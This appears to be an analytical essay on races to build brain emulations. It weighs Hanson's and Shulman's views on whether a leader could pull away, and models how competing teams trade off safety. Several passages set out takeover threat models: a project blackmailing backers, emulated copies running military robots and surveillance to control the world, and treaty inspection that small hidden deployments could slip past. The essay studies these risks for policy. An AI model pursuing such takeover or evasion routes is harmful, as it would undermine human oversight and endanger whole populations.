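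The advantage would shrink as soon as a second project had cheap emulations to sell, because competition would push the price down towards $50 for everyone. It would also shrink if computers ran short. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, expected emulation owners in a competitive market to bid up the rent on computers until it equalled what emulations could earn, so the profit would go to whoever owned the computers.

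Yudkowsky also pointed out that many software companies keep their source code private and sell only services. AI companies now do this, and they also use their own models for research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic approved in May 2026, up from a few percent at the start of 2025. It also notes that companies use such systems internally first. But the companies then sell access to everyone, including rivals, as Hanson would expect. If an emulation project did the same, the competitors it was trying to outpace could hire its emulated engineers.

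Shulman thought a profit-seeking project would wait for this reason. He argued that the only project with a cost-effective design would earn a far higher return on research spending than anyone else. Selling the technology early would probably mean losing control of it, since property rights in such a valuable design would be insecure. It would also turn several future monopolies into crowded markets. The leader could greatly increase the emulations' value by improving them in private first. But waiting is only attractive if the leader expects the gap to widen. If its nearest rival is a year behind and catching up, the leader has a strong reason to sell while it still has no competition.

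Miller's point that a follower could borrow against its future profits looks weaker in the model, because a loan buys the follower more *h* but doesn't change its *e*. If the leader can run 20 engineers on the hardware that the follower needs for one, the follower has to borrow enough for 20 times the hardware to match the leader's rate of research. Lenders might agree if *a* is below 1, because the leader's advantage will then fade and the follower can expect a profit, but if *a* is above 1 they may never be repaid.

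The leader could borrow too, perhaps by offering extremely high interest, as Shulman suggested. But he also raised the risk that a powerful enough firm could ignore its creditors. Lenders who believed his argument would therefore be wary of financing the leader, and those who didn't would have less reason to offer it special terms. The leader would thus find it hard to raise unlimited money on the promise of an explosion.

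### How many engineers could the leader run?

If a government backed the project, Shulman expected it to hand over a large share of the country's server farms, enough to run many millions of copies at normal speed. If a private firm led, he thought a government would probably take over the technology. But he thought a firm left alone could grow by funding research with the profits from music, games and books its emulations made. As its costs fell, lower-paid work such as telephone services would also become profitable.

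If an emulation costs $50 an hour to run and earns $200, each hour of paid work pays for four hours of computing. The firm could expand very quickly until it ran out of customers or computers. Finding customers would be harder now than in 2008, because a project that relied on selling entertainment would have to compete with AI that makes text and music cheaply.

In Shulman's account, the billionaires and chief executives the project secretly approached could also provide time on their server farms. The project could promise them a huge reward, convince them that its aims were good, or threaten and blackmail them. Each time it approached someone, one more person would learn the secret, and anyone with enough computers to be useful could also back a rival.

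The 2026 forum post's estimate of 20,000 AI chips per emulation provides a check on the figure of many millions. After a thousandfold gain in efficiency, an emulation would need 20 chips, at about $40 an hour. A cluster of 100,000 chips, the size of xAI's Colossus, could then run 5,000 emulated engineers. One million engineers would need 200 such clusters and cost about $350 billion a year. If each ran at five times human speed, 200,000 of them on 40 clusters could do the work of a million people. A rich government might just manage this, but a firm could not do it in secret.

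If both projects have the same hardware and there are 5,000 engineers rather than the 10,000 in the earlier example, a one-year head start gives the leader a much smaller advantage. When the follower begins, the leader has 1.6 to 1.8 times as much knowledge, whether *a* is 0.5, 1 or 1.5. If *a* is 1.5, the leader runs away only after four years, and a follower with a third more hardware could catch up by then. Shulman's scenario therefore needs a very large stock of computers when emulated engineers become affordable. It is most plausible if there is a hardware overhang, and least plausible if computing power is the last requirement to be met.

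### Would copies of one person work as a team?

Shulman thought copying would give the leader a better workforce as well as a bigger one. Copies of one person start with the same aims, so a project could build a group with "an utterly unprecedented combination of cohesion and scale". Such a group might leak fewer secrets to followers, and it could act as a single buyer to acquire computers in several countries.

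Shulman developed the idea in his 2010 paper, which defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations that are each ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Most of a superorganism's advantages come from the freedom to delete copies. People work much better when rested and interested than when tired or bored. A project could therefore save an emulation's state at its best moment, start a fresh copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman estimated that this might multiply productivity severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour.

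The project could also run controlled experiments on education, teaching thousands of copies in different ways and starting each new round from the ones that performed best. It could alter the emulations to imitate the effects of drugs or surgery, which would usually leave a copy impaired or mentally ill but might occasionally improve it. Some of these methods would work only on emulations of the person they were developed for. That would help the leader keep its advantage, because a rival with emulations of someone else couldn't use them.

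Shulman's method of keeping copies loyal also relies on deletion. The project would test copies in staged situations and inspect their software. It would then replace each working copy with a fresh one from the same saved state before its values had time to change. Unlike human employees, the copies could agree to limit their numbers without a court to enforce the agreement. That would protect the project's profits, because a group that copied itself without restraint would soon drive down its own wages.

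This requires people who don't mind being deleted. Shulman cites a 2009 survey in which philosophers considered a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer that the person dies. Someone who thinks the person survives might regard deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers accept the risk of death. Answers about a thought experiment are weak evidence of how anyone would behave when facing deletion, but a project would only need to find one willing person with the right skills.

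Hanson, who had already doubted that copies would be unusually loyal, didn't expect them to cooperate well enough to support a strong cartel. He noted that ideological movements split, and that it would take time to learn how to change human nature much. He has also argued that modern economies deliberately give up some benefits of close cooperation. Family clans cooperate very well, but industrial societies weakened them because clans favour their own members and discourage people from moving to the jobs that suit them best. He expects firms that employ emulations to be just as wary of depending on one clan of copies.

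His point about specialisation applies strongly to research. Improving an emulation takes knowledge of neurons, chips, software and psychology, and a million copies of one engineer would have the same blind spots. The project could train its copies in different subjects or scan several people, but the group would then be more like an ordinary company. Regular deletion also conflicts with learning. A researcher is most valuable after years of experience, when her values have also had the longest time to change. Saving a new state after each period of study, as Shulman proposed, would preserve both the experience and any change in values.

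Shulman's argument, however, only requires the copies to stay united for the months or years in which the leader is far ahead, and he thought they would know that breaking up would start a dangerous scramble for power. A small founding group with a shared purpose, tested often, might well hold together for a year. Hanson's expectation seems more likely over ten years, with copies doing different jobs in different countries.

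### Do returns to research fall too fast?

There can be no direct evidence about *a* for emulations until someone has made one. The closest evidence comes from software, where economists estimate the returns to research effort, or *r*. If research effort grows by 1% a year, efficiency grows by *r*% a year in the long run. If twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, *r* equals *a*.

| Source | What it covers | Returns to research |
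|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill, cited by Chan and colleagues | Three subfields of AI | 1.2 to 1.9 |
| Erdil and colleagues, cited in *GATE* | Several kinds of software | About 1.25 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | AI training as a whole | About 1 |

*GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, includes computer vision and computer chess among the kinds of software. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) bases its figure on AI training becoming about three times as efficient each year while the number of researchers and the computing power for experiments also roughly tripled. All these estimates put *a* close to or above the dividing line. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reviewed the evidence available at the time and found it inconclusive.

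Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half if *r* stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after AI had taken over all AI research, and nothing else got in the way. The philosopher David Thorstad is more sceptical. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he argues that predictions of rapid self-improvement rest on assumptions about growth that lack enough support.

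Ideas get harder to find in every column of the earlier table, so that familiar objection does not by itself rule out a runaway lead. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* notes that each idea can be found only once, and that AI researchers have already used up easy gains such as removing duplicated text from their training data. Even with *a* at 1.5, a project with a fixed staff would make smaller percentage gains each year. The leader runs away at that value because its staff grows faster than the work gets harder.

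Another objection is that research depends on more than researchers. In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg observed that computing capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically. He attributed this to steps that have to happen one after another. An emulation project's sanity tests are such steps, and they also use computers that could otherwise run emulated engineers.

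Burtsev shows how such delays limit even strong feedback. In his model, once research is fast enough, more research speeds up the feedback only if the development cycle also gets shorter. If each improvement leads to two more of the same size and a cycle takes six months, a small advantage can at most double every six months. The feedback would then give a leader with a one-year head start a gain of at most a factor of four, compared with the factor of thousands possible in the simplest version of Shulman's model. Faster emulations would shorten the tests, so this limit would weaken over time.

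In other ways, emulations suit Shulman's argument better than AI does. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate 9% for recent models, based on engineers' own reports. They consider those reports too optimistic but think the effect is growing. The figure is uncertain partly because a better AI model helps with some research tasks and not others. An emulated engineer can do anything a human engineer can do at a computer, so doubling the efficiency of emulations would double the number of researchers who can do the whole job. The feedback would therefore be at full strength as soon as those researchers became affordable.

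The leader could not keep pulling away forever, because an emulation can only become so efficient before it stops being a copy of a human mind. If the easy savings run out as Hanson expected, *a* might start above 1 and later fall below it. The leader would pull ahead at first, and the follower would catch up as both approached the same limit. Hanson and Shulman could therefore both be right about the returns to research and still disagree about the outcome. The outcome would depend on how much the leader could do with its temporary advantage, which is determined by how many emulated engineers it could run and how well it kept its method secret.

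AI poses a more basic problem for Shulman's argument, because the leader can pull away like this only if it alone has cheap expert labour. That was a reasonable assumption in Hanson's scenario, where no other form of machine intelligence arrives first. But the best AI systems already complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours or days. Chan and colleagues estimate that if such systems reached expert level at today's running costs, a single leading developer would have enough computing power for the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. If a follower could rent AI researchers for less than the leader's emulated engineers cost to run, copying those engineers would give the leader almost no advantage. The emulated engineers would be useful mainly for work that AI still did badly. According to Chan and colleagues, GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging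 tasks that experienced people can complete.

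## Would governments treat it as a race they must win?

The leader would need many computers and a secret method to pull away, and a government could provide more computers and keep the secret better than a firm could. In the comments on *Emulations Go Foom*, Shulman doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood emulations would leave a leading project in private hands. He expected cheap copies to push wages below what people need to live on and upset the military balance. Emulations would soon outnumber everyone else, so democracies would have to deny them the vote or hand them political power. He thought governments were more likely to let private citizens own nuclear missiles than to knowingly allow these changes.

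### What a takeover would do to the gap

Shulman expected the government to use national security laws once it learned that a firm had a low-cost method. It might not act sooner, because a prototype that costs $3 million per hour of thought has no obvious military use. But waiting for the low-cost method would give the firm years to move abroad or sell its technology.

A takeover could widen the gap because secrecy laws would make it harder for staff and suppliers to pass on what they knew, and export bans would keep equipment from foreign rivals. If the follower described earlier, with one year of work that money can't shorten, went only twice as fast instead of ten times as fast, its lag would rise from 1.9 years to 3.5.

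A takeover would also alert rivals. Foreign governments might doubt a firm's claim to have a working emulation, but they would find it much harder to ignore a state that had just seized the firm. Some would start crash programmes, as Stalin did two weeks after Hiroshima. The leader might also lose foreign scientists who couldn't get security clearance. Nationalisation would therefore probably leave private followers further behind but bring in new, state-funded ones.

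### From a short lead to lasting control

In Shulman's scenario, a government would scan a few loyal experts, put some of their copies in charge of military robots, and have others watch the population. The state would then be safe from revolt, and its nuclear weapons would deter invasion as they do today. The remaining copies, thinking a thousand to a million times faster than people, would improve their own design and build up industry until the state could control the rest of the planet. Hanson had allowed that a leading nation might dominate the world as much as Britain once did, but Shulman thought its dominance would be far more extreme than any past empire's.

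Shulman and Armstrong (2011) explained how a lead of months could have this effect. Their subject was AI, but the argument requires only that research speed up enormously once machines do it. One new generation of weapons rarely lets a country disarm a nuclear rival safely, but a rival a few months behind might then be many generations behind in technology. The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, so a gap of a few months would not be unusual.

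Yudkowsky imagined an even tighter race, in which one state has working emulated researchers a day before anyone else. If they think 10,000 times faster than people, they can do more than a year of research every hour. But he assumed that extremely powerful computers already existed, and he accepted that the first emulations would give no special advantage if they ran at a hundredth of human speed. Miller's prototype would run at only a tenth of human speed, so this scenario, like Shulman's, needs a hardware overhang or years of cost-cutting first.

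Emulations might also weaken nuclear deterrence. In his 2010 paper, Shulman considered a first strike that would destroy the enemy completely but lead to retaliation that killed 90% of the attacker's population. Human citizens would regard that as a catastrophe, but a group of copies that routinely deleted and replaced its members might accept it, as long as some copies survived.

Hanson answered the paper in Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs*. He argued that intense loyalty has worked in families, teams and firms, but much less well in nations. He also argued that copies doing different tasks would adapt to them, and that it might be impossible to merge what they learned into one mind. He thought that property rights, contracts and trade would provide most of the benefits of coordination more cheaply. His arguments are a good reason to doubt that one group of copies could run the world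 for long, but a state that disarmed its rivals in the first year would already have done much of the damage.

### Miller's prisoner's dilemma

Miller predicted enormous government spending and also worried about how governments would compete. In *Billion Dollar Bots*, he suggested that the American and Chinese armed forces might face a prisoner's dilemma. Both might prefer that everyone slow down to make emulations safe, but each might do better by taking huge risks to win, whatever the other did.

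Miller gave no numbers, but a simple example shows how it works. Suppose each country values winning safely at 100, a safe win by its rival at 20 and a disaster at 0. A careful project has a 5% chance of causing a disaster if it wins, and a rushed one has a 30% chance. If both countries behave alike, each has an even chance of winning. If only one rushes, it has a 90% chance of winning. The table gives each country's average result, with the American one first.

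| | China is careful | China rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **US is careful** | 57, 57 | 22, 65 |
| **US rushes** | 65, 22 | 42, 42 |

If China is careful, the United States gets 65 by rushing and 57 by being careful. If China rushes, the United States gets 42 by rushing and 22 by being careful. Rushing is better for the United States in both cases, and the same is true for China. Both therefore rush and get 42 each, although each would have got 57 if both had been careful.

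Miller hoped the United States would be so far ahead that China wouldn't try to win and the American military could go slowly. He doubted this would happen, given how fast China was growing in 2008.

### Hanson's reply

In the comments on his first post, Hanson objected that there need not be a race to win. He saw emulations as like almost any technology that displaces competitors by lowering costs. Firms and countries would adopt emulations because they were profitable, whereas nuclear weapons are useful only for war. The combined effects might be very large, as with other technologies, without making anybody fight.

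Hanson developed this in *Total Tech Wars*, a post of 29 November 2008. Every new technology leaves some people better off than others, so anyone can describe it as a war between winners and losers. A group that believes its opponents want total victory will refuse to share or trade, and will put everything into winning. Its opponents will then have good reason to do the same. Hanson concluded that a total war exists whenever any substantial group believes it does. He wanted people to avoid creating one through careless talk, and hoped that emulation firms would simply seek profits and come to depend on one another.

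The example above supports him if losing is less terrible than Miller assumed. Suppose a country values its rival's safe victory at 60 instead of 20, because it expects to go on trading with the winner. If both are careful, each now gets 76. A country that rushes against a careful rival gets only 69, so it has no reason to rush first. But if its rival rushes, it gets 56 by rushing too and 47 by being careful. Each country should therefore do whatever it expects the other to do. With these numbers, it should rush only if it thinks its rival is more than about 46% likely to rush, and a few alarming speeches could raise its estimate above that level.

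If losing is worth 20, reassurance would not help, because rushing is the better choice even against a rival that is certain to be careful. In this example, that remains true until losing is worth about 41. Miller and Hanson therefore disagree largely about what happens to the loser.

Shulman and Miller thought the loser had a lot to fear. Hanson expected self-interest to restrain the winner, as it has restrained rich and powerful people in the past. Shulman replied that powerful groups usually gain by trading with weaker ones or taxing them, but that this reason for restraint would disappear once human labour was worth less than the cost of keeping a person alive. He thought most winners would plan to disarm other people, not kill them. Miller argued that war is rare today mostly because it is unprofitable, and that people fight much more when they can profit from it.

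Yudkowsky accepted that expectations could cause a race and decide its outcome, but only if progress is somewhat steep. One project can then dominate if everyone keeps secrets, but not if they share. If progress is smooth, nobody can take over even when rivals share nothing. If a single discovery can put one project far ahead, sharing may not prevent a takeover, because one member can make that discovery and keep it to itself. Yudkowsky thought AI belonged in this last category.

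Hanson's *Total Tech Wars* argues that the effects of emulation could depend on which of the required technologies arrives last. If good scans and cell models come well before cheap computers, emulations will replace workers gradually. But if computers are already cheap when one group makes the final breakthrough in cell modelling, that group could gain enormous wealth. If it also believed it was in a total war, it might use that wealth to gain an overwhelming military advantage.

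This is a large concession, since cell models are the most likely obstacle today. History still supports Hanson's warning that governments overestimate the advantage of moving first and have wasted money on many technological races they thought they had to win. Brian Tomasik, a researcher at the Foundational Research Institute, shared some of Hanson's concern about careless talk. In *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013), he favoured cooperation between countries but warned that publicising the danger of an arms race might speed it up.

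### Skimping on safety to finish first

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled how much safety competing teams would give up. They wrote about AI, but said the model applied to other races in which finishing first brings a large advantage.

Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. When *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

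The model has three levels of information. If no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, all choose *s* = μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to 1, so weaker teams take more risks. If all teams know each other's capabilities as well as their own, the leading team chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, up to 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team.

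This last result holds because the second team can win only by setting its safety level more than Δ below the leader's. If the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, the second team gains nothing by doing so, because the extra risk cancels out the value of winning. If the leader took more precautions, the second team would be tempted to overtake it.

The table shows the chance of disaster from the paper's formulas when μ is 2. At that value, differences in capability can matter up to twice as much as giving up all precautions.

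| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Each knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams, more enmity and more information all make disaster more likely here. But extra teams can lower the risk when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that cut corners. With an enmity of 1 and μ at 10, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%.

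In this model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its advantage. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, allowed for luck. They considered two states and gave the one with the better score, *k*, only a better chance. State *i* beats state *j* with probability

exp(*mk*ᵢ)/(exp(*mk*ᵢ) + exp(*mk*ⱼ)),

where *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. With a lead of 0.2 in *k*, a state wins 55% of the time if *m* is 1, 77% if it is 6 and 98% if it is 20. Greater decisiveness usually makes the race more dangerous, because giving up some safety then buys a larger chance of victory.

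Luck also changes the effect of knowing a rival's progress. Two states that learn they are far apart have less reason to compete, while two that learn they are close may cut safety drastically. In the paper's main example, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when *m* is above about 6, and safer when *m* is below that. A state that knows only its own capability may cut safety to compete with a rival that is far behind or too far ahead to catch.

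The paper also considers races in which the loser's tests can cause a disaster too. Each state then receives only part of the benefit of its own caution, so both spend less on safety. A losing emulation project could easily add to the danger if it kept running badly tested copies after another project had won.

### The day the prototype becomes public

Before anyone has a prototype, projects know their budgets but not whether their methods can work. This is close to the case where no team knows even its own capability, which is the safest in both models. News of a success would end much of this ignorance and bring in more projects, and governments that recognised the stakes might become more hostile. In the table, at an enmity of 1, the risk is zero with two teams that don't know their own capabilities and 67% with five that do. These figures are only illustrative, but the changes would all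 raise the risk.

The news would also show roughly how far behind each rival was. At an enmity of 1, a leader with a known lead of 0.8 would accept a 20% risk of disaster. If new money let its nearest rival cut that lead to 0.3, the leader would accept a 70% risk. The fast followers in Hanson's account would therefore make a takeover less likely but give the leader more reason to take risks. A leader far ahead, as in Shulman's account, could be more careful, but its rivals would then have to trust it with that power.

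Leaks would have a similar double effect. An earlier draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), linked decisiveness to the number of plausible routes. If a prototype's method stays secret, rivals must still search among many routes, so luck matters a lot. If the method leaks, they know what to build, and the race depends more on who has the most equipment and is willing to cut the most corners. Something like this happened with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942, American officials could predict fairly well how much longer the bomb would take, and secrecy and spending rose sharply.

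The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 is probably the closest parallel to a public prototype. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that President Eisenhower made the speed of the American satellite programme a priority only after the launch, although both countries already knew about each other's programmes. An American launch attempt that December failed. South Africa, in contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret between 1979 and 1990 without setting off a race with its rivals.

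The models assume that teams are careful only because a disaster would harm everyone, including the team that caused it. This assumption fits emulation badly. If a slow prototype goes mad, the main victim is the emulation. Its makers lose time and money, but outsiders are in little danger. A project could therefore skimp on sanity tests even more readily than the models predict, but with much less risk to the world. The danger to outsiders would grow once states ran large numbers of fast copies or gave them control of weapons.

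### Treaties and inspection

Shulman did not want the race he described. He told Hanson that if a technology was likely to give everything to the winner, the world could either agree on measures such as treaties backed by inspection, or trust the motives of the leading developer, and he preferred treaties. *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman 2009) considers emulations and designed AI together, because either might design its own successors too quickly for people to think them through or supervise the process.

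Inspectors can look for nuclear weapons programmes because these need rare materials and large, specialised plants. Shulman and Armstrong pointed out that AI research needs only skilled people and computers, so inspectors would have to monitor both throughout every country that signed a treaty. Emulation is easier to monitor at first, because a project scanning a human brain would need thousands of microscopes, and a treaty could require their makers to report every sale.

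Inspection becomes much harder once a scan exists, because a state can copy the file and needs only computers to run it. A million emulated engineers would be difficult to hide because they would fill 200 clusters the size of Colossus. But a hundred would take up only 2% of one cluster, and inspectors would have to distinguish them from ordinary AI programs. A treaty would therefore work best if countries signed it before anyone finished a scan, but that is also when they would be least convinced that they needed a treaty.

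Treaty violators would also be hard to punish. Countries can impose sanctions on a state that secretly builds a nuclear bomb, but a state that secretly started runaway research might soon be strong enough to ignore them. Shulman and Armstrong suggested that a country with a decisive lead could instead enforce safety rules on everyone. That could slow later research, but it would require accepting the monopoly that a treaty is supposed to prevent.

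Shulman also suggested in 2010 that groups of closely cooperating copies could help solve global coordination problems. Rival states might, for example, choose an inspector together, test her emulation thoroughly and send copies of it to every large computing centre. But they could do this only after emulations had become cheap, which would be too late for the first race.

### Joint projects and agreed disclosure

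Armstrong and colleagues found in their model that merging teams was usually the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams. At an enmity of 1, going from five fully informed teams to two lowers the risk from 67% to 42%. Working together might also reduce enmity. If enmity fell to 0.5, the risk would drop further, to 23%.

The partners in a joint project would have to trust one another with the method, and any of them could later leave and use it, as Britain did after working on the American bomb. Yudkowsky raised the harder problem that a partner might secretly keep back a trick that let it run emulations ten times faster than everyone else. A joint project between allies could also frighten the countries left out. It would be easiest to arrange before the first success, while nobody knew who was ahead, because afterwards the leader would have to give up its advantage.

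A less demanding option is for states to agree to tell each other how far they have got without revealing how they did it. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggested that such agreements could show which states had no real chance of winning, and that those states might then accept a share of the technology in return for staying out. The state leading in emulation could let foreign examiners question its prototype, and could disclose what the prototype cost to run, while keeping its cell models secret.

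But states would have to believe what they were told. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had only four. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that honest disclosure might have prevented the race. There is some reason to doubt this, since by their own figures the United States had built more than 1,000 by 1965, mostly after it knew the truth.

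Honest disclosure can also do harm. If two states learn that they are almost level in a highly decisive race, both have a strong reason to cut back on safety. If one learns that its rival is about to pull far ahead, it may attack while it still can. Secrecy avoids some of these reactions, but Armstrong and colleagues note that it also makes it harder to build the trust an agreement requires. States would do best to disclose early, while many methods still seem possible and no state can be confident that a small lead would bring victory.
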